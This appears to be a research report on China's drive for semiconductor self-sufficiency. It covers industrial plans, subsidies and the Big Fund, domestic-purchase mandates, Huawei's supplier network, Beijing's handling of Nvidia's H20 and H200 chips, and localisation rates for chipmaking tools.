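In September 2020 Xi told a meeting of scientists that China relied on imports for "some critical devices, components, and raw materials". According to CSIS, he compared the urgency of technological independence with that of China's nuclear weapons programme in the twentieth century. The State Council had already acted on this concern through tax policy. Its Document No. 8, released on 4 August 2020, exempts a chip factory from corporate income tax for ten years if its process is 28 nm or finer and the project runs for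 more than 15 years (gov.cn's *China stresses high-quality development in integrated circuits and software* (2020)). Chip designers, packaging and testing companies, and makers of chip equipment and materials received shorter tax breaks.

Document No. 8 also let favoured companies import equipment duty-free for a limited time. CSIS takes this to mean that the government saw foreign machines as a temporary step towards self-sufficiency. The scholars Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt, whom CSIS cites, think Beijing was offering chip projects practically unlimited support.

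China's five-year plans set priorities for the whole government, and officials prepare them over many months. For the 14th plan, covering 2021 to 2025, more than 60 official think tanks produced over 130 research reports, and Xi headed the drafting committee, according to the China Leadership Monitor. In October 2020 the party's Central Committee made technological self-sufficiency "a strategic pillar of national development" but gave no figures. CSET's translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), notes that the committee's earlier proposals had no numerical targets either, so the omission was not necessarily secrecy prompted by the foreign backlash to Made in China 2025. *Self-sufficiency rate of China's chip industry to reach 70%* (Chen, 2020) had repeated the old target on the website of the state-run China Daily that August.

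The wording became stronger in October 2025, when the Central Committee adopted a proposal for the 15th plan that called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs along the "full chain" (*quan liantiao*) in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. China Galaxy Securities' *“十五五”开新篇章，半导体迎战略新机遇* (2025), a broker's note to investors, interprets "full chain" as support for everything from design to materials, whereas earlier support had gone to single links. This overstates the change, since Document No. 8 had already covered most of the chain.

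The legislature passed the final plan in March 2026. Its section on industry includes key parts, components and special-purpose materials, according to excerpts in China Electronics News' *“十五五”规划纲要中的半导体蓝图* (2026). But chips were not the plan's main technological theme. *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Kreab, found far more references to AI than to integrated circuits, and a separate chapter on computing power. Kreab thinks the plan puts less weight on chip self-sufficiency as the measure of success and more on using computing across the economy.

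### The September 2026 electronics plan

On 15 September 2026, China's industry ministry and main economic planning agency released a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing. The plan has 17 tasks and lists "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first under basic industrial strength, according to *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (Chi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The planners want better processors and memory, improvements to both mature and advanced processes, and faster development of design software and core IP. They also want to support AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

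Analysts who spoke to Chi counted six segments in the plan: design, manufacturing, packaging and testing, equipment, materials, and design tools. One of them, Zhang Xiaorong, head of a Beijing technology research institute, said that a break in any link would stop the whole system, so all had to advance together. Zhang added that the planners had written "solving choke points" into the 17 tasks.

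In May 2018, a month after the ZTE order, the same ministry's chief engineer promised more resources for "core technologies such as artificial intelligence chips and sensors" (Beijing Review's *Nation Aims for Core Tech Breakthrough* (2018)). He presented this as part of a push to bring AI into manufacturing, and his examples were finished products. The newspaper series later that year went deeper into the supply chain but covered each technology in a separate article. By 2026, the ministry had made a complete supply chain a goal in itself.

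The weak points have changed less than the words used to describe them. Zhang named lithography machines, design software and high-end materials or components, all of which have counterparts in the 2018 series.

The electronics plan also aims to raise the industry's annual revenue above 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, about 10 trillion yuan more than now. One analyst told Chi that chips could become a leading export. A company can therefore follow the plan by selling cheap mature chips abroad, without making China any safer from an embargo.

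### Washington can take relief back

Of the four lessons, this one has the least direct support in leaders' words. Xi warned in August 2020 that China would face "an external environment with more adverse forces" for some time. That is compatible with distrust of American promises, but he did not mention them. The clear statements come from scholars in 2025, and many concern the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers under the American rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

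Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics thought the H20's return might slow the switch to Chinese chips for a while. But companies that relied on it risked another shortage if Washington tightened its controls again or Nvidia stopped deliveries under political pressure. Shen Yi, an outspoken professor at Fudan University, compared such a company to someone who builds a house on another person's foundation. Li Yan wrote in September that China could not "harbor any illusions or wishful thinking" about the contest with the United States. Her view deserves extra attention because she works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the Ministry of State Security's think tank.

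Duchâtel and colleagues, who collected these comments, found that Chinese analysts expected the drive for self-reliance to continue even if the United States relaxed its rules. Jin Canrong of Renmin University thought the truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan that October was unlikely to end the tensions.

The Chinese government's behaviour also suggests that it distrusted the new US permissions. It summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible security flaws in the H20, just after the chip became available again. In September it told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials who trusted the permissions would have had more reason to let companies buy while sales were allowed. They may also have feared hidden controls in the chips or wanted to protect Huawei's sales. These three motives are compatible, and the public record doesn't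 show which mattered most.

### Dependence should run the other way

Xi's April 2020 speech also contains his clearest statement about using other countries' dependence on China. In the Chinese text, he wants to tighten international production chains' dependence on China to gain a strong ability to deter foreigners from deliberately cutting off supply and to retaliate if they do. One widely used English translation, which CSIS quotes in its study of Chinese strategy, misleadingly has him seeking deterrent capabilities "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners".

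The mistranslation makes a threat of retaliation sound like a plan to start an embargo. The practical difference is smaller than it seems, because a country can deter an embargo by threatening one in return only if it is able to impose one. But the Chinese text does not support the claim that Xi announced an intention to cut other countries off.

The party's English edition translates the deterrence clause accurately but softens the words around it. Xi spoke of tightening foreign dependence on China, which the English renders as "deepen China's involvement in global industrial chains". He also called for "assassin's mace" technologies, using a Chinese expression for a decisive and often hidden weapon, but the English refers only to technologies that provide a decisive advantage. He listed high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment as the strengths to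 build on.

Tom's Hardware's *China seeks to enhance rare earth advantages* reports that the draft of the 15th five-year plan sought both to enhance China's advantages in rare earths and to achieve breakthroughs in chips. Jin attributes China's greater willingness to confront the United States partly to its discovery that it has leverage of its own, including rare earths.

### Did the CHIPS Act change anything?

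In the eight years before Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, China created the Big Fund, announced Made in China 2025, renewed the fund with another $35 billion, issued Document No. 8 and started its 14th five-year plan. The act cannot have caused any of these.

Even so, China's foreign ministry objected to the act the day after Biden signed it, and the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, objected later that month. Both opposed the provisions aimed at China, which include the guardrails. The subsidies became a trade dispute later, in January 2025, when China's commerce ministry said that domestic companies had complained of cheap American mature-node chips and that Biden's subsidies had given the sellers an unfair advantage.

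That September the ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips made at 40 nm and above, and another into "discriminatory" U.S. measures on semiconductors. One commentator on the Chinese news site Guancha expected the anti-dumping investigation to make Chinese companies re-examine their suppliers and buy more at home. That investigation is the best evidence that the subsidies affected Chinese policy, though only modestly. It concerned a trade remedy for ordinary chips and did not change the course of the AI hardware programme.

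China did not immediately try to outspend the United States. After the export controls of October 2022, officials reportedly considered new subsidies of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion), but the plan was on hold by January 2023, according to a Bloomberg report that CSIS cites. The CHIPS Act's influence on what came later is hard to isolate because the controls followed only two months after the act and did far more damage to Chinese companies. The Chinese commentary of 2025 that Duchâtel and colleagues survey is mainly concerned with the controls.

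The CHIPS Act guardrails probably confirmed a distrust of foreign chipmakers that Huawei's loss of TSMC as a supplier had already caused. A senior American official told CSIS that even before October 2022, China's effort to remove U.S. and allied technology from its chip supply chain was "an eleven" on a scale of one to ten.

### Disagreement inside China

Few Chinese writers publicly reject self-reliance as a goal. They differ over how much foreign technology to keep using in the meantime and whether copying it is the right method.

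The government wants both independence and trade. The State Council's Document No. 8 promised deeper international cooperation and offered its benefits to foreign companies that set up in China (Ma (2020), in *Govt unveils policies to bolster chip industry*). The same month, Xi (2020), in *Speech at the Symposium of Experts in Economic and Social Fields*, called for less dependence on foreign markets but insisted that China would stay open and would work with American companies and state governments. The *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information* industry, a Chinese government plan translated by CSET, contains the same tension. It calls for more import substitution in semiconductors and also for more electronics exports, which depend on good relations with foreign buyers.

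Some engineers also argue for openness. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry*, admit that China still makes too few of its core components, lags in advanced chip processes and depends on others for high-end software. They want to overcome these chokepoints with foreign partners still involved, and they recommend openness as one of four directions for the next decade, along with innovation, supply chain resilience and wider use of technology.

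In *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan* (2025), Ye Tianchun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' microelectronics institute, Zhu and colleagues want China to move from "catching up and substituting" to "path innovation", which means trying new transistor designs and stacking chips in three dimensions. Ye's co-authors include members of industry alliances for chip equipment and parts. Even if China copied every foreign machine, it would still be following a route that others had chosen. The drawback of Ye's approach is that fabs could make less use of methods that companies elsewhere have already proved.

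Chip buyers have probably resisted localisation more than any scholar has. In 2018, journalists described companies that put their brands and profits ahead of industrial policy. Those companies had a good argument, since a bad part can ruin a product. They showed their disagreement in what they bought, which is one reason the government later began regulating their purchases.

### What the public record leaves out

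No minutes of the relevant Politburo meetings are public. The available texts have passed through party editors, who sometimes published them after a long delay. The party journal Qiushi published Xi's April 2020 speech only at the end of October, without explaining the delay (Bloomberg's *China's Xi Wants to Diversify Supply Chains Amid US Curbs* (2020)). The United States tightened its rules on Huawei twice between the speech and its publication, so a reader in November 2020 would naturally have mistaken it for a response to those changes.

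CSIS thinks that Chinese leaders became deliberately vague about industrial policy after the foreign reaction to Made in China 2025. If so, silence about a target does not mean that officials have abandoned it. Duchâtel suspects that Chinese experts also hide any doubts from foreigners, so scholars may agree less than their published commentary suggests.

The documents also don't show how much ZTE mattered compared with later events. CSIS, which argues that ZTE was the turning point, accepts that the measures against Huawei and Fujian Jinhua, the loss of the EUV machine and the trade war also influenced Chinese thinking. The documents don't record how much money or growth Xi was prepared to give up for a domestic supply chain, or whether anyone in the leadership argued for giving up less.

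## How does China make its companies buy Chinese?

China's government spent heavily on domestic chips and chipmaking tools for years before many Chinese companies wanted to buy them. It now funds the suppliers, tells some customers what to buy and controls how many foreign AI chips enter the country. American export controls have made it easier to get companies to buy Chinese, because those that might lose their foreign suppliers have their own reasons to look for domestic ones.

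### Why fabs avoided Chinese machines

Before a fab uses a new machine in production, its engineers have to qualify it. They run test wafers, compare the results with those from the machine they already trust, and adjust the manufacturing steps before and after it. This can take many months, during which the machine brings in no revenue. If it later lowers the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) by even a few percentage points, the fab can quickly lose more than it saved on the price.

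Chinese toolmakers need fabs to use their machines in full production, because many faults only show up there. Subsidies could pay a toolmaker's engineers, but they couldn't make a fab risk its wafers to give those engineers data. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes decades of official pressure to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results. Chinese toolmakers did no better, supplying only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened.

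The government has tried to insure buyers against some of this risk. Under a scheme that began in 2015, makers of newly developed equipment insure it for the customer's benefit, and the central government pays most of the premium. But a payout does not bring back a phone maker that switched foundries because its chips arrived late.

The threat of a ban changes the fab's calculation. Suppose a fab needs one machine for five years. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A foreign machine costs 20 million yuan and spoils 1 million yuan's worth of wafers a year, while a Chinese machine costs 24 million yuan and spoils 3 million yuan's worth. Over five years the costs are:

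- Foreign machine: 20 + (5 × 1) = 25 million yuan
- Chinese machine: 24 + (5 × 3) = 39 million yuan

The foreign machine is cheaper and better. Suppose, though, that its maker might have to stop supplying service and parts, and that the fab would then lose 60 million yuan in production while it found a replacement. If the chance of a cut-off is *p* each year, the chance of one within five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. The fab multiplies that chance by 60 million yuan and adds the expected loss to the cost of the foreign machine.

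| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Chance within five years | Expected cost, foreign machine | Cost, Chinese machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25.0 million yuan | 39 million yuan |
| 1% | 4.9% | 27.9 million yuan | 39 million yuan |
| 5% | 22.6% | 38.6 million yuan | 39 million yuan |
| 10% | 41.0% | 49.6 million yuan | 39 million yuan |

The Chinese machine becomes the better choice once the yearly risk is a little above 5 percent, even though neither machine has changed. After what happened to Fujian Jinhua and Huawei, a Chinese fab could easily believe the risk was higher than that.

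The example is too simple because it assumes that the Chinese machine contains no American parts and covers only one machine. Since a fab needs all its machines, replacing one American machine gives the fab little protection until it has replaced most of the others. This gives the government a reason to coordinate purchases instead of leaving them to each company.

Some companies began replacing American suppliers without being ordered to. By 2021, the NAND flash maker YMTC had more than 800 employees working on this full-time, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The effort was already two years old, and the United States did not put YMTC on the Entity List until December 2022. YMTC formed partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. It also studied which foreign companies supplied parts to American toolmakers and tried to buy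 from those companies directly.

### The Big Fund and other public money

The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies, usually as a minority investor. Its money comes from the finance ministry, state-owned companies, local governments and, in the third phase, China's six largest state banks.

| Phase | Founded | Capital | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Fabs, which received about two-thirds of the money; also design and packaging |
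| II | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | Fabs again, with more for tools and materials |
| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Fabs, tools, materials and other weak links |

The dollar figures use the exchange rates of the time, and the second phase is listed at $35 billion in some American accounts. The third phase is slightly larger than the first two combined and can run for 15 years, which suits toolmakers, who may need a decade to develop a machine.

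The Big Fund has owned shares in both fabs and the companies that sell them machines. It has invested in SMIC, and in March 2026 it was the largest shareholder of the toolmaker Piotech, with 16.5 percent (Liu, 2026, *China chip toolmakers move to consolidate in self-reliance drive*). When a fab accepts some spoiled wafers to help a Chinese toolmaker improve, most of the benefit goes to the toolmaker and its later customers. An investor in both companies can therefore gain from a purchase that the fab would have refused on its own.

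Provinces and cities have their own funds. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, counted more than 15, worth about $25 billion. The city of Hefei provided most of the initial money for CXMT, now China's leading maker of DRAM. CSIS estimates all public funding since 2014 at $150 billion, though such totals depend on whether the analyst counts loans, cheap land and shareholdings at full value.

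Tax relief is less visible. Besides the ten-year exemption for fabs at 28 nm or finer, the State Council's 2020 policy gives fabs at 65 nm or finer five years without corporate income tax and another five at half the normal rate. From 2023 to 2027, chip companies can also deduct 220 yuan from their taxable income for every 100 yuan they spend on research. Most of these measures support Chinese suppliers without giving fabs a reason to buy from them, and the 2020 policy made foreign equipment cheaper by allowing duty-free imports.

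### Rules about what companies may buy

In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. The government has not published such a rule. Three people told Reuters that a company seeking approval to build or expand a fab must prove through its purchasing tenders that it will reach 50 percent. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make exceptions for advanced production lines that need machines no Chinese company can supply. They want the share to reach 100 percent eventually.

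Because the rule sets an average, a fab could easily reach half by buying Chinese furnaces and cleaning machines without replacing its foreign lithography and inspection tools. Even so, the rule gives Chinese toolmakers production data from fabs that would not have tested their machines voluntarily. Chinese companies supplied 35 percent of the domestic tool market in 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024.

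CSIS reports that in 2024 China's industry ministry told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign semiconductors from their networks by 2027. In April of that year, the Wall Street Journal described a narrower order that covered the processors at the core of the networks, where the American companies Intel and AMD had most to lose. The narrower version is more plausible, because a telecom network contains thousands of minor components that nobody could replace in three years. In December 2023, the finance and industry ministries gave government offices similar guidance, telling them to buy computers with processors from an approved list. The first list contained only Chinese processors.

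The state owns or finances many data centres, so it can directly influence which AI chips they buy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had ordered state-funded data centres less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The city of Beijing wants its AI computing centres to use only domestic technology by 2027.

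Some local governments also subsidise the use of Chinese chips. According to the Financial Times, provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on Chinese chips. Companies had complained that these chips used more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

Officials have the least control over private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which buy very large numbers of accelerators and compete with foreign AI developers. Officials have relied on meetings, warnings and import controls to influence what these companies buy.

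### Huawei and its suppliers

A toolmaker needs a fab that will test its machines, and the fab needs customers who will accept its early chips. Huawei has had little choice but to connect toolmakers and fabs since 2020, and it can do so because it designs chips, sells phones and servers that use them, and has money and engineers to lend.

In March 2023 China's government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new programme for chip self-reliance. CSIS regards Huawei as the group's effective leader and thinks it has unusual influence over semiconductor policy. Five months later Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that Huawei designed and SMIC made. SMIC gained a customer that would buy millions of advanced chips despite low yields, which a company with access to TSMC would probably not have accepted.

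Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, founded in 2019, has bought stakes in dozens of suppliers of materials, design software and components. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2023 that Huawei was secretly building fabs under other companies' names, with about $30 billion in state support. The city of Shenzhen partly or wholly owns some of the companies linked to Huawei, including the toolmaker SiCarrier and the chipmakers Pengxinwei and SwaySure. The Commerce Department has put all three on the Entity List.

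Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in 2023 that the company had replaced 13,000 parts and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards in three years. In February 2025 he reportedly told Xi that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. These figures are hard to check because he did not explain how he measured self-sufficiency or which companies he counted.

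Alibaba and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing, so they have reason to avoid relying on its chips. Alibaba designs its own accelerators and has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of one model. The chip-equipment makers Naura and AMEC also have to serve fabs outside Huawei's network, and they compete for orders with SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei.

The state is also encouraging toolmakers to merge. In 2025 Naura took control of Kingsemi, which makes machines for coating wafers with photoresist. In June 2026 Piotech, which specialises in thin-film deposition, announced plans to buy a controlling stake in Wuxi Shangji Semiconductor, a smaller company that makes etching machines and deposition tools that use a physical process instead of a chemical one. Liu describes the deal as part of a campaign to create national champions. A larger toolmaker can offer a fab several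 machines that work together and one team to service them, which should make qualification easier.

### The H20: Washington says yes, Beijing hesitates

The H20, Nvidia's less powerful accelerator for Chinese customers, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, about half the American limit of 4,800. But its fast memory makes it useful for inference, which means running a trained AI model. Chinese internet companies ordered it in large numbers in early 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the Trump administration blocked sales that April.

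In July the administration said it would allow H20 sales to China again, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the U.S. government 15 percent of the revenue from them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was selling China only its "fourth best" chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that the remarks led regulators to discourage purchases of the chip.

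Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip without announcing a ban. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that it could. Officials then asked companies why they needed the H20 when Chinese chips were available, and urged them to avoid it, especially in government work. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the U.S. ban on the chip began.

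The H20 was fairly easy to refuse because Chinese accelerators could do some of the same work and companies still had Nvidia chips they had bought earlier. The H200 was more tempting, with a total processing performance (TPP) nearly seven times as high.

### The H200: 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. By May 2026 Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

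By then the Chinese government had its own approval process. According to *The Chip Paradox*, a blog post by jeffxiong, China's industry ministry required buyers to apply for a licence and explain why domestic chips would not do. But Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase. Both agencies may have been involved. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had not yet earned anything from H200 sales in China.

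The Chinese government relaxed its position in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips. The companies had to state how many they needed and why. According to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026), the total might be less than 200,000, under half of what Chinese companies had requested. For comparison, a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026).

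Officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training AI models and to prefer Chinese chips for inference. This policy protects Chinese chipmakers in inference, where they can compete most easily, and gives AI developers some help in training, where domestic chips are weakest. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) called it a "middle-ground solution" that would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

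ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. Their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips kept outside the mainland. They directed the companies to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them all. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

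On 17 November Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data centre revenue. If each chip sold for $25,000, the $2.4 billion covered just under 100,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded sales for most of the stock in Hong Kong.

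Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes Nvidia as choosing to leave a market that Jensen Huang had defended for years. The timing partly supports this, since Huang had just resigned and Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. But the Chinese government was already refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia had little business left to give up. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better chips.

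The episode shows that the Chinese government can keep a foreign chip out even when China's largest technology companies want it and the U.S. government allows the sale. It shows less clearly that those companies then buy Chinese chips. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with American rules. The order is worth over $35 billion at list price, though Chinese officials could still block delivery.

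Even parts of the state have kept buying from Nvidia. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around Nvidia's restricted chips. According to *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026), local governments backed some of these projects and others belonged to universities. The total includes buildings, power systems and projects still at the planning stage, so the chips cost less than that. Local officials who want a working computing centre this year evidently do not always follow the central government's wish to build up a domestic industry.

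### Failed companies and corruption

Large subsidies attracted people who knew little about chips. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), founded in 2017, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on a fab for advanced chips. Its founders had no chipmaking experience, but they won support from a district government in Wuhan and hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC. HSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of an ASML lithography machine in December 2019 and soon pledged the unused machine to a bank as security for a loan. The local government took over HSMC in 2020, and the company dismissed its staff the following year without having produced chips commercially.

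HSMC was one of at least half a dozen large chip projects that failed around that time. In October 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission complained about companies with "no experience, no technology and no talent" entering the industry. Tsinghua Unigroup, then YMTC's parent company, was a far more serious business, but it borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted on its bonds in November 2020. YMTC survived. Failures are normal when investors back many risky companies, but people learned little about making chips from HSMC's failure.

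In July 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators detained Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and targeted several executives of Sino IC Capital, which managed its investments. They announced an investigation of the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, the same month. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in May 2025. The government still created a third phase of the Big Fund, larger than the second, less than two years after the 2022 arrests.

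Local governments also duplicate one another's projects. In January 2026 Zhejiang Province announced five-year targets for making 7 to 3 nm chips, AI processors, photoresists and speciality gases. Shanghai and Shenzhen already had similar ambitions. Advanced fabs need engineers who are scarce throughout China, so three half-staffed projects may achieve less than one fully staffed one. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

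### Can protected companies become good ones?

Governments in South Korea and Taiwan also protected young industries, but expected them to export. In *How Asia Works* (2013), Joe Studwell calls this "export discipline". A South Korean company that wanted cheap loans had to show that foreigners were buying its products. Foreign customers had no political reason to accept a bad product, so the government could use their orders to judge which companies deserved more support.

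China's toolmakers and AI chip designers sell mostly at home, where officials pressure customers to buy Chinese. If a fab buys a Chinese etching machine to meet the 50 percent rule, the sale does not prove the machine is good. The government may then keep funding a weak supplier because its revenue is growing. American restrictions add to the problem because many foreign companies will not risk dealing with a supplier on the Entity List.

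Defenders of China's approach reply that its home market is large enough to provide the competition. Chinese makers of electric cars competed for domestic buyers before they exported in large numbers. Chinese AI chipmakers face some of the same competition. At least nine Chinese companies, including Huawei, Baidu and Cambricon, have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, according to CSIS. An internet company that must buy Chinese can still choose among these suppliers and will probably avoid the worst ones.

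The reply is convincing for accelerators and for common tools such as etching machines, where a fab can compare several suppliers, but much less so for advanced lithography, where very few Chinese companies are trying to compete. Each merger also weakens the reply by leaving fabs fewer suppliers to choose from. If a fab must buy half its machines from Chinese companies and only one or two make what it needs, it can do little about a bad supplier.

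## Which tools, materials and design software can China supply itself?

A chipmaker in China can buy domestic machines for most of the steps in making a 28 nm chip. It still depends on foreign suppliers for lithography, much of its inspection equipment and the better grades of photoresist. Chinese designers of advanced processors rely mainly on American software. Published figures for the domestic share of these products range from almost zero to more than two-thirds. The share does vary that widely between products, but analysts also measure it in different ways.

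### What a localisation rate measures

The localisation rate is the share that domestic suppliers hold, measured in machines or money, for China or the whole world. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports two rates for 2025 from the Chinese research firm Jiwei. Chinese toolmakers received about 23 percent of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment that year. They had made 35 percent of the machines installed in fabs, up from 25 percent a year earlier.

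Both figures can be right if Chinese machines cost less. Suppose fabs install 100 machines, 35 of them Chinese, and the average Chinese machine costs 55 percent as much as the average foreign one. The Chinese share of spending is then

(35 × 0.55) ÷ (35 × 0.55 + 65) = 23 percent.

Chinese toolmakers charge less than their rivals, but the mix of machines probably matters more. An advanced lithography scanner costs tens of millions of dollars, many times as much as a furnace or a cleaning machine, and Chinese fabs buy nearly all their scanners abroad.

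The 35 percent figure for Chinese-made tools probably covers only the machines that fabs installed during 2025, which fits the wording of *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). The Electronic Times treats it as a share of all the machines already in Chinese fabs, while CSIS gives the same number as a share of the domestic market. A ten-point rise in one year is hard to believe for the whole installed base. The number of machines in the country would have had to grow by 15 percent if every machine added in 2025 had been Chinese, and by two-thirds if half had been. If the figure covers only 2025 installations, the domestic share of all machines now running is well below 35 percent.

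CSET measures shares of the world market instead. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, give Chinese companies these shares of worldwide sales in 2025:

| Type of machine | Chinese share of world sales |
|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, and China buys roughly a third of the world's chipmaking equipment, so a tenth of the world market for these firms would be about 30 percent of the Chinese market. CSIS says local firms supply 40 percent of China's market for etching and thin-film deposition. That is higher than this rough conversion suggests, so CSIS may be counting something other than revenue.

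CSET explained in its first study, in July 2025, that the world shares are based on revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights. The data do not show where each machine went, and they omit tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, so they may understate what Huawei's network can do. They also include in China's share the sales of Mattson Technology, an American-based toolmaker that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016.

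Customs records of shipments from the United States understate American toolmakers' sales in China, because the companies build many of their machines in Southeast Asia. China recorded only $2 billion of chipmaking tools shipped directly from the United States in 2025, down more than 34 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. American toolmakers sold several times as much to customers in China.

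### Etching and deposition

China's best etching machines come from AMEC, based in Shanghai, and Naura, based in Beijing. AMEC is strongest in machines that cut into insulating materials. By the end of 2024, it had installed more than 4,000 etching chambers of the type used mainly for that work, and 1,025 of the type used mainly on silicon and metals, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). Naura puts its own total at 3,000. One machine usually has several chambers, so the number of machines is smaller. In 2024 each company had about 5 percent of the world market for dry etching, which uses gas instead of liquid. American firms had 59 percent and Japanese firms 29 percent.

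Naura's etching machines are in use at 14 nm, and SMIC is testing them on a 7 nm line, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. One of Reuters' sources credited the government's 50 percent rule with speeding up the work. AMEC advertises machines for 5 nm and beyond, yet TrendForce (2026) reported in February that SMIC was still checking AMEC's 14 nm equipment. Both can be true because an advanced chip goes through dozens of etching steps of very different difficulty, and a machine "used at 5 nm" may perform only one of the easier ones.

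Chinese companies' share of the world market for deposition machines rose from 2 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2024 and nearly 10 percent in 2025. Among them, Naura leads in physical vapour deposition, which knocks atoms off a block of metal so that they settle on the wafer. Its share of that market rose from 1 to 10 percent in five years. Piotech leads in chemical vapour deposition, which forms the film from reacting gases, and AMEC entered that market in 2024. When Piotech listed its shares in 2022, it told investors that Chinese fabs used its machines at 14 nm and above. Naura also supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm line, according to CSIS.

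The gap is widest in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Chipmakers need it for the complicated shapes of the most advanced transistors. China's Piotech sells machines for it, but Chinese companies had less than 1 percent of the world market in 2024, and their share had not grown in the previous five years.

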